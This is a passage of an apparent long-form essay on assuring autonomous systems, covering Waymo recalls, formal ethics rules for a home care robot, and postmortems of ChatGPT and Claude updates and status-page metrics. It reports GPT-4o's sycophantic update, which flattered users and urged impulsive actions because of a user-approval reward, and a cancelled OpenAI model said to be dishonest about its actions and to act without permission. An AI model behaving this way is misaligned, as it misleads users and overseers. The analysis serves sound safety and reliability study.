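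The recall process did not require a longer wait. Waymo's amended report describes what the new software was supposed to improve but includes no test results or target. By comparison, the FDA's change plans for medical devices require the manufacturer to set the pass mark before testing an update. The DMV similarly requires evidence before it lifts the ban and the cars return, but it has not published how much evidence would be enough.

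An earlier recall suggests that the problem extends beyond freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The company said it had fully installed the correction by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction.

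The correction may still have helped. The fleet grew, the period after the update was almost a year, and publicity may have led more people to report violations. Suppose cars illegally passed 10 of 1,000 stopped buses before the update and 20 of 10,000 after it. Two-thirds of the incidents would come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by 80%. NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses to tell a partial success from a failure. Even a partial success may not be acceptable when the people at risk are children crossing the road.

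While its cars are off the freeways, Waymo cannot gather new evidence there in the usual way. It can build lane closures on a test track and vary them in simulation, but both contain only the situations that engineers think of, as the taxiing and emergency-brake projects showed. It would help to also have people drive the cars on freeways while the software runs without control of the steering or brakes. Engineers could then compare the software's intended path with the closed lanes at thousands of real construction sites, without exposing road crews to a car that might not recognise them.

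## Ethics and understandability in a care robot

It is harder to say whether a care robot should open the curtains for someone who is not dressed than whether a robotaxi should stay out of a closed lane. The person's right to decide may conflict with protecting their privacy. Researchers based mainly at the University of York have spent several years turning such questions into requirements that engineers can test. Their usual example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home.

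*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a care robot with movable arms, cameras that follow the user's limbs, a voice and a touch screen. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls. The robot can also work the lights and curtains and call a remote support team. A human carer would ask permission and close the curtains without being told. Townsend and colleagues group the norms behind such behaviour as social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC).

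Nobody had a settled way to write such norms down for a machine. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2022) lists open research problems from a workshop in Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. It describes specifying autonomous systems as more a craft than a science.

### From privacy to a rule about curtains

An engineer cannot test a robot for something as broad as privacy, so Townsend and colleagues narrow each principle in five stages, ideally with users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers taking part. The group first lists the principles that matter in this setting. It then looks for proxies, which are concrete things that stand for a principle, and links them to the robot's abilities. One proxy for privacy is that outsiders do not see the user undressed, which is linked to the robot's ability to open the curtains. One proxy for autonomy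 is that the robot follows instructions. The first rule is therefore that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

In the third stage, the group looks for ways the rule could do harm and finds that it could expose an undressed user. In the fourth, the group settles the conflict between autonomy and privacy by deciding that privacy matters more here and adding an "unless" clause, which the researchers call a defeater. Finally, the group checks the new rule for problems and finds that a refusal could badly upset the user, so it adds a second exception.

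*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) expresses the rule in a formal language with time limits.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user asks for the curtains to be opened |
| Response | Open them within 60 seconds |
| Unless the user is undressed | Refuse within 30 seconds |
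| Unless the user's distress is above "medium" | Open them within 60 seconds |

The last exception that applies takes precedence, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. The order of the exceptions has to be explicit. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that logicians often read "unless" as "or", which produces inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions.

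The formal language also requires some decisions. Experts who tried it had to give a number instead of writing "in a few minutes". They also had to set a time limit whenever they forbade an action, because a permanent ban would disable one of the robot's abilities. Some people would nevertheless want a permanent ban for privacy.

### How software finds faults in the rules

Two rules can each be sensible and still be impossible to follow together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that translates a whole set of rules into logic and searches for timelines of events that obey or break them. If L(R) is the set of all timelines that obey every rule in R, a rule r is redundant when

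L(R without r) ⊆ L(R)

A rule r is redundant if removing it permits nothing new. To test this, the tool looks for a timeline that breaks r but obeys all the other rules. Suppose the first rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. The second requires it to signal at once that it will open them, with the same exception, and the third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. No timeline can break the first rule without breaking one of the others, so the first is redundant. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would be needed.

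The tool can also show that rules are too strict. In another example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if everyone wants it to stay for half an hour. The opposite fault is a gap in the rules, which lets the robot obey all of them and still do something harmful. The tool finds gaps only for harms that someone has specified.

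### A fall and a smoke alarm

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through a conflict between rules for a related robot, ALMI, which helps people with mild impairments cook and calls for help in emergencies. One rule requires it to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within 4 minutes if it finds the user on the floor. If the user does not agree to the call, the robot must not make one for 4 minutes.

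Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot may not call before 12:04. If a smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it has to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at 12:03 instead, the robot has until 12:05 and can obey both rules by waiting until 12:04. The conflict arises only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

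Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The robot can then always obey both rules, but it may still wait up to a minute before reporting a fire. If the user falls and there is no fire, the robot now respects their refusal for one minute instead of four. An exception for smoke alarms would fix the conflict without either drawback. The researchers give the alarm priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules, but they leave this out of their revised rule.

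A worse fault in the same rule was that the robot would have treated an unconscious person's silence as a refusal and not called for help. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. To check this, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts.

### What the experts found

Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine projects with 233 rules. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive strictness and 38 gaps. These add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The tool took about 20 seconds to find one conflict and one gap in the dressing robot's 31 rules, which had 39 exceptions, and it raised three false alarms. Many of the conflicts probably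 escaped the manual review because they arose only in unusual combinations of circumstances.

Rule writers without technical training have to understand the errors that rule-checking software reports. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) use a language model to explain in everyday words why rules are inconsistent. They say that this makes writing and checking the rules more efficient, but the rule writers in the study also co-wrote the paper, and no control group worked without the tool.

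Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts in fields such as ethics, law and psychology to write rules for the dressing robot. They wrote 14, and the researchers added 7 to test other parts of the language. The software found 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies. The experts confirmed them all and reduced the 21 rules to 16. The conflicts arose mainly because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. Catching such slips is useful, but it gives little evidence of whether the method helps people who disagree about what is right.

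### Checking the robot's design

Getir Yaman and colleagues next compare the rules with the robot's planned behaviour. They describe the control software as a set of states, such as "idle" and "dressing", with conditions for moving between them. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences of events and reports any that break a rule. The design broke one of the five rules they checked.

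In that sequence, the user falls and agrees to a call for support, and the robot then abandons dressing. The design requires the call to go through within a minute, but the rule for abandoned dressing gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt and blocks the call until then. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, so the researchers relaxed it. This seems to be the wrong fix, because a person on the floor would wait longer for help while the robot asked about dressing again. The rule for falls, as printed, also allows only one minute. Adding an exception for falls to the dressing rule would be safer.

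The curtain rule passed verification, but it applies only when the user makes a request. According to the design description, the robot also opens the curtains after a fall, without checking whether the user is dressed. It could therefore expose a half-dressed person lying on the floor without breaking the rule. There may be a good reason to open the curtains, such as letting rescuers see in, but somebody should weigh it against privacy first.

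Model checking also assumes that the robot's readings are correct. The rule depends on whether the user is undressed and how distressed they are, and the robot has to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. If it misjudges either, it can follow the rule and still do the wrong thing. Showing that the readings are correct requires testing the sensors and the learned models that interpret their data.

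### Weighing benefits and harms between people

A robot could follow every rule about individual actions and still be a bad thing to put in someone's home. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose an assurance case whose top claim is that using the system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Four principles support this claim: benefit, avoidance of harm, respect for human autonomy, and justice.

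The developers work out what each affected group gains, what risks it bears and how the system limits or extends people's control over their own lives. The argument from justice then has to show that this distribution is fair. Transparency supports that argument, because people can't judge the distribution without knowing how the system works and what its developers assumed. An invented example for the dressing robot might begin like this.

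| Person | Benefit | Possible harm | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can dress without waiting for a carer | A strained arm, a fall, being seen undressed | Depends less on carers, but the robot can refuse requests |
| Paid carer | Less lifting | Fewer paid hours | Has to respond to the robot's calls |
| Visitor | None | The cameras record them | Has no say in the recording |

A conventional safety case would focus on the physical harms in the third column. Adding up each column would not be enough either, because a large benefit to the user does not compensate the visitor, who takes on a risk and gets nothing. The developers could reduce this unfairness by switching off the cameras when the robot is idle or by having it announce that it is recording.

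The pattern sets out the questions developers should answer, but gives no common scale for comparing a strained arm with a lost hour of pay. Porter and colleagues applied it to a hypothetical robotaxi service, so it is too early to say whether it changes what companies build. Its most practical advantage is that it puts the reasons in writing, so a carers' union or patients' group can challenge them.

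### Who has to understand what

The original curtain rule required the robot to tell the user that it could not open the curtains while they were undressed. The formal version requires only a refusal, so a robot that just said "no" would pass, even though a confused user would not know what to do next. If it matters that users understand the robot, the specification needs a separate requirement for that.

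Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, show that much of this can be made precise. They turned 146 requirements for a dressing robot, derived from a hazard analysis, into 117 distinct formal requirements. Forty-two of the original requirements concerned communication and support for the user's decisions. For example, the robot must say when it is trying to detect a garment and remind the user not to move the garment. They defined "timely" as 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, based on a specialist's experience with dressing experiments.

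Stating a requirement as a number can also reveal that it is weak, which gives people a chance to object. For example, "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions with the user became a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that missed one possible collision in ten would meet this requirement, but few people would call it highly accurate when it moves its arms around a frail person.

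The transparency standard IEEE 7001, published in 2021, distinguishes five groups of people who need different information. For the dressing robot, their needs might be as follows.

- The user needs to know why the robot refused and what would change its answer.
- A visitor or other bystander needs to know that the cameras are on.
- A safety certifier needs the rules, the design and the test results.
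- An accident investigator needs a record of what the robot sensed and did.
- A lawyer or expert witness needs to be able to explain that record in court.

According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. In the draft, the first level for users required a description of how the system works and what it does in typical situations, and the second required interactive training. At the third level, the user could ask why the robot had just done something, and at the fourth, the user could ask what it would do in a given situation. The fifth required continuous explanations adapted to the user. A designer can choose a level for each group at the start, and an assessor can check whether the product reaches it.

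The levels describe what the robot offers, which is easier to check than whether users understand it. A user test can check their understanding. The requirement might be that, after a refusal, at least 90% of users can say why the robot refused and how to get the curtains opened. If 29 users take the test and all succeed, the developers can be 95% confident that the true share is above 90%, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. The participants would have to resemble the people the robot serves, including those with poor hearing or memory.

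### Explanations and misplaced trust

A user who understands the robot should also notice when it is wrong, but studies suggest that explanations do not reliably help with this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants answer questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants themselves. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

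People can trust a robot too much even when it explains nothing. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided people to a room before a staged fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot during the alarm, although it had just guided half of them badly. The experiment took place in a university building, and some participants may have suspected that the alarm was staged. The result is still a warning for home care, where users may be frail and have nobody else to ask.

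Developers should measure how often users accept the robot's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose users accept 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice without explanations, and 90% and 70% with them. Users may say they prefer the version with explanations, but the difference between the two rates has fallen from 30 percentage points to 20, so they have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

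A tester could have the dressing robot announce that a coat is fastened when it is not, and count how many users notice. The developers could then try explanations meant to help people check, such as "I cannot see the top button", and keep only those that lead more users to notice the error.

### When the user, the norms or the model change

The stakeholders write the rules before the robot meets its user, and they may not know that user's habits and culture. Calinescu and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They recommend keeping the rules in guardrails, which are separate runtime checks on the robot's actions, so that engineers can change a rule without fully retraining the robot. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a system that can add or remove rules during operation, using firefighting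 drones as the example.

Changing a system's rules during operation can create conflicts between them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient withdraws part of their consent during a walk, the new rule forbids the tracking while an older one requires it to continue, and the controller gets stuck. The system's designers have to decide in advance how an activity may end, as well as when it may start.

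The software can recheck a few dozen rules in under a minute, so computing time is no reason to skip the check after a change. Getting the stakeholders together again takes much longer. A sensible compromise might be to let users adjust certain settings, such as how long the robot waits before asking again, within limits the stakeholders have approved, and to send any other change back to them.

A change to the learned model is easier to overlook because the rules stay the same. Suppose a user asks the robot to open the curtains once a week while undressed, and the camera system fails to recognise this 2% of the time. The robot will expose the user about once a year. If an update makes the system better at recognising clothing in general but raises this error to 5%, it will happen two or three times a year. The proof that the design follows the rule will still hold. After each update, the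 developers would have to test again how often the system fails to recognise that a user is undressed, with users of different ages, body shapes and styles of dress.

### Can rules do the work of ethics?

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can write down everything a good carer knows. Townsend and colleagues agree, citing Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They claim only that rules can capture some key features of a principle, and they expect people to keep adding exceptions for as long as these make a worthwhile difference. This is a good reply for a robot with a few simple tasks, but a weaker one where the right action depends on a tactful compromise. For example, when someone asks for the curtains to be opened, the printed rule allows the robot only to open them or refuse, while a human carer might offer a dressing gown first, respecting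 both privacy and the request.

People also disagree about which exception should take priority. One person may think that a distressed user should get their way, and another that distress makes it more important to protect the user from being seen. Townsend and colleagues argue that a fair discussion makes the result legitimate and shows where people still disagree, but that some conflicts will stay unresolved. If the people involved cannot agree on requirements, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a good outcome.

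That reply depends on who takes part. ALMI's developers chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. But professionals filled both the group of five experts who wrote rules for the dressing robot and the group of eight in the larger study. Neither paper lists anyone who needs help getting dressed, though such a person might know at once whether they would rather be refused or seen.

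Finally, managers might let a certificate replace their judgement. A manager could point to 16 consistent rules and a verified design, and stop asking whether residents are lonelier since the robot arrived. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances but do not set its overall objectives. Checking the rules therefore cannot show that the robot's purpose is good. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives the rules a precise logical form, says that an ethical review of the entire system "remains essential".

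To make sure someone carries out the review, a regulator or buyer could insist that the certificate identify the design version and rules it covers, and that people outside the project, including users, look for harms the rules miss. For the dressing robot, these reviewers could start by asking what happens to the curtains when an undressed user falls.

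## Updates that made ChatGPT and Claude worse

The designers of a dressing robot can list its tasks and write a few dozen rules for them, but AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude take requests on almost any subject, so nobody can list every way an update might make them worse. Both companies have released updates that passed their tests and then drew complaints from users, and both have explained in some detail what went wrong.

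### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

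In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

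A simple model with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let the total reward be

R = (1 − w) Q + w A

where Q is the score from all the other signals, A is the score for user approval and w is the weight on approval. Suppose an honest answer has Q = 0.9 and A = 0.5, and a flattering one has Q = 0.6 and A = 0.9. At w = 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. A change that raises w to 0.35 leaves it ahead, by 0.76 to 0.71. Two such changes raise w to 0.5, and the flattering answer now wins by 0.75 to 0.70. A team that tested each change alone would have found no problem. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

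### Good results and uneasy testers

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. However, some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong call.

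The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was the thumbs-up rate, the kind of signal the update had just been trained to increase. Developers who train a classifier keep the test images separate from the training images for the same reason. OpenAI's test used new conversations but judged them by a standard similar to the one used in training, so a model that had learned to please people would pass.

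OpenAI also did not require a test for sycophancy before a release, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. A simple test would be to submit the same mediocre essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks. If the marks differ in 400 such pairs, an unbiased model should give the higher mark to the user's version about 200 times. It would do so 230 times or more in fewer than one in 500 repetitions of the whole test.

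The testers were right this time, but OpenAI has not said how many of them had doubts, or how often similar doubts about earlier models turned out to be wrong. Giving every doubtful tester a veto would probably block some good updates. A more practical rule would be to delay the release until someone has turned the doubt into a specific test and run it.

OpenAI changed its release process in roughly this direction. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and personality issues as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. Previously, it had used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and the tests that could block a release had focused on malicious users. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase with volunteers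 in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A model's answers can also get worse without retraining. In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces each one to the serving infrastructure, the software and hardware that pass requests to a model and turn its calculations into text. The table counts the days from each fault's introduction to its correction. Anthropic gives no exact detection dates, so these counts are upper limits on the time to detection.

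| Fault | Introduced | Known share of requests | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% for Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Not published | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Not published | 9 or 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 or 18 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It affected few requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, and far more requests went to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change, so it took at least 24 days to find the cause. The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming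 tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go to the same server.

A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused the corrupted output. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic had earlier reported 56.5 hours of trouble with the same two Opus models (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*), probably because of the same fault.

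The compiler fault had a longer history. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the serving software picks one, usually from among the most likely. Claude is too large for one chip, so it runs on several, which must all identify the same tokens as most likely. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format rounds probabilities of 0.400 and 0.401 to the same value, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. The chips could therefore get different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token.

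Engineers found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. In dependability terms, this fault was dormant until removing the workaround activated it.

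The model's learned parameters stayed the same in all three cases. An assurance case that identified the system only as "Sonnet 4" would have seemed as valid on 31 August as in July, even though up to one request in six was going to the wrong server. The assurance case also has to name the serving software, settings and hardware, and someone has to review it when any of them changes.

### Why the tests missed them

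Anthropic already ran benchmarks and tried changes on small groups of users before a general release. Anthropic says its tests did not capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also relied too much on tests with noisy results. A rough formula shows how much noise matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of d in a model's success rate p, at the usual 5% level of significance, testers need about

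n = 16 p (1 − p) / d²

answers from each version. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a misrouted request lowers this to 60%. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and the test needs about a million answers from each version. At 16%, the rate falls by 3.2 points and 2,500 answers are enough. Asking both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, but a benchmark of ordinary size would still miss the fault in its early weeks. A benchmark that went straight to the correct servers could not detect it at all.

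A test for one symptom needs much less data. Thai characters should almost never appear in answers to English questions unrelated to Thai. If they appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a simple search through 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic added such a check after the incident, but this kind of check only works for symptoms that somebody has already thought of.

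The compiler fault depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before or after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not reported, which made all three faults harder to investigate. Weakening those rules would speed up diagnosis but sacrifice a lot of privacy, so Anthropic decided to build tools that make better use of the reports users choose to send. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality tests on the live system.

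### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Six months later, users complained about Claude again. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints on 14 April 2026 in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes to the product built around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default before answering, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its own tests, the change made Claude Code much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Unlike the other two, this change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic announced within the product.

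On 26 March, a change to save costs introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but instead it did so at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

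On 16 April, two days after Nolan's article, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The 2025 faults had overlapped similarly, and in both years Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

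### Did the remedies hold?

Anthropic's 2025 remedies seem to have helped only with the parts of the system they covered. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that its serving infrastructure was working properly, which had taken weeks the year before. But its tests did not at first reproduce the new problems, which came from a default setting, the handling of past reasoning, and an instruction. A fuller remedy would have included testing the product as customers receive it. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt.

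OpenAI had a smaller failure after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about such creatures. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses. The word then spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples.

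The goblins were harmless, but they arose in a similar way to the problem with the GPT-4o update. In both cases, a reward meant for one purpose encouraged something else, and the usual tests did not show it. The promise to check behaviour before each release did not prevent the goblins, and probably could not have, since nobody would have thought to test for them. OpenAI's staff and users noticed them.

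There is better evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to block releases. In September 2026, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking for permission. Before May 2025, such problems would not necessarily have blocked a release. OpenAI also publishes much more about smaller updates than it did then. For example, its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an incremental update and includes tests for hallucination, deceiving users, and the kinds of cases that users had flagged.

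### What status pages report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the availability of their services on status pages. The Claude figures for June and August come from Anthropic (2026). The OpenAI figures for the winter come from OpenAI (2026), and those for September come from OpenAI. An API lets other companies' software use the models, and Codex is OpenAI's programming tool.

| Service | Earlier figure | Later figure |
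|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 98.82% (90 days to 10 June 2026) | 99.36% (90 days to 26 August 2026) |
| Claude API | 99.17% (same period) | 99.46% (same period) |
| Claude Code | 99.02% (same period) | 99.38% (same period) |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% (December 2025 to March 2026) | 99.26% (page of 3 September 2026) |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% (same period) | 99.97% (same page) |
| Codex | 100% (same period) | 99.94% (same page) |

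The June figure for claude.ai means about 25 hours of downtime in 90 days, and the August figure means about 14. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. ChatGPT's 99.26% in September covered 16 components and was lower than the figure for any one of them, presumably because a problem with any one component counted against the whole group. The figure for ordinary conversations alone was 99.95%. OpenAI also warns that its figures are averages across all models and customer types.

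Status pages record visible failures well, but not poor answers. On 16 June 2026, for example, about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed with an error for up to two hours (Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026)). The company that provides OpenAI's status page counts "degraded performance" as uptime (*Status Pages*). Claude's page runs on Atlassian software, and an Atlassian employee replying to Hulamani's *How do Stauspage calculate Availability* (2021) said that only partial and major outages lower the uptime figure. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, counts major outages in full, partial outages at 30% and degraded performance at zero.

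A company can therefore announce a problem without lowering its uptime. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported possible trouble with a model under the heading "degraded performance", which its provider's rule counts as uptime.

The Claude Code bug lasted 15 of the 90 days before 10 June, or 17%. If Anthropic had counted those days even as a partial outage, at the 30% weight GitHub uses, Claude Code's uptime would have been at most 95%. Its status page showed 99.02%. That figure is defensible because the program was running and the bug affected only some sessions, but customers could not learn anything about the bug from it.

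### Counting bad answers

A fault that makes answers worse can affect more requests than an outage without changing the reported uptime. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests a day, spread evenly over a 30-day month. It goes down completely for 3 hours, leaving 125,000 requests unanswered. Later, a fault makes 5% of the answers clearly worse for 10 days, which affects 500,000 answers. The status page shows 99.58% uptime (717 of 720 hours) with or without the fault.

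A quality-adjusted measure counts requests instead of hours:

availability = 1 − (U + s D) / N

N is the number of requests, U the number without an answer, and D the number of answers that the fault made worse. The severity s is 1 if a worse answer is as bad as no answer. The result is then 1 − 625,000/30,000,000, or 97.92%, and the worse answers account for four times as much of the loss as the outage. If a worse answer is only 30% as bad as no answer, the result is 99.08%, and the worse answers still account for more than half of the loss. For medical or legal advice, s could be greater than 1, because users may act on a wrong answer but can look elsewhere if they get none.

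D excludes the mistakes the model normally makes, so measuring it requires comparing the live system with a reference copy known to work. The company could send a random sample of requests to both and have graders compare the answers without knowing which system produced them. The graders should not rely on users' ratings, because judged by thumbs-up alone, the sycophantic GPT-4o might well have raised the quality-adjusted figure while it was doing harm.

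Companies have reasons to prefer the simpler measure. Anyone can check whether a server responds, but people can dispute the choice of s and the graders' standards, and a company could adjust both to make its results look better. Publishing both figures together, with the grading method, would be sensible.

### Staged release, live tests and rollback

A staged release, like Waymo's phased updates, starts with a small share of users and expands in steps as long as the results look good. If the GPT-4o update had stayed with 1% of users, it would still have reached up to about 5 million people in a week. But OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first stage, and the update passed it, so adding more stages wouldn't help if they also measured the wrong thing.

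A fault can also be small at every stage and grow afterwards. The routing fault at Anthropic affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests until a separate change made it up to 20 times as common. Other faults take time to appear. A tester who uses Claude Code for 20 minutes won't see a fault that affects only sessions left idle for an hour. Anthropic now plans soak periods, in which a change that might make Claude less capable runs for a while before more users receive it. Soak periods also delay good updates, including repairs.

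Continuous tests send known questions through the live system and raise an alarm when the results get worse. They can catch problems that start after a release, such as the growth of the routing fault. Their sensitivity is hard to set. A test that runs every hour with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 438 false alarms a year, and engineers will stop paying attention. Reducing the chance to 0.1% cuts this to about 9, but the test then needs more questions to detect the same decline. The questions must also resemble real use, including long and interrupted sessions. In most of the incidents at both companies, users reported the problem before any automatic test detected it, so monitoring also needs an easy way for users to report bad answers.

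Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works best when the company notices the problem soon and knows which change caused it. OpenAI could replace the whole GPT-4o update in about a day, before it understood what had gone wrong. Anthropic had three overlapping faults and first had to work out which changes to reverse. It reversed the compiler change for Opus 3 eight days after doing so for Haiku 3.5. Rollback also cannot undo what has already happened, such as a decision someone made on a flattering chatbot's advice.

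Sometimes the previous version has the same fault. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found out where the goblins came from. Going back to GPT-5.4 would have reduced the goblins but lost every other improvement, so OpenAI told the new model to avoid goblins in its standing instructions for Codex. Such an instruction is quick to add and remove, but it hides the learned behaviour without changing it, and even one short instruction can do damage elsewhere, as Anthropic's word limits did.

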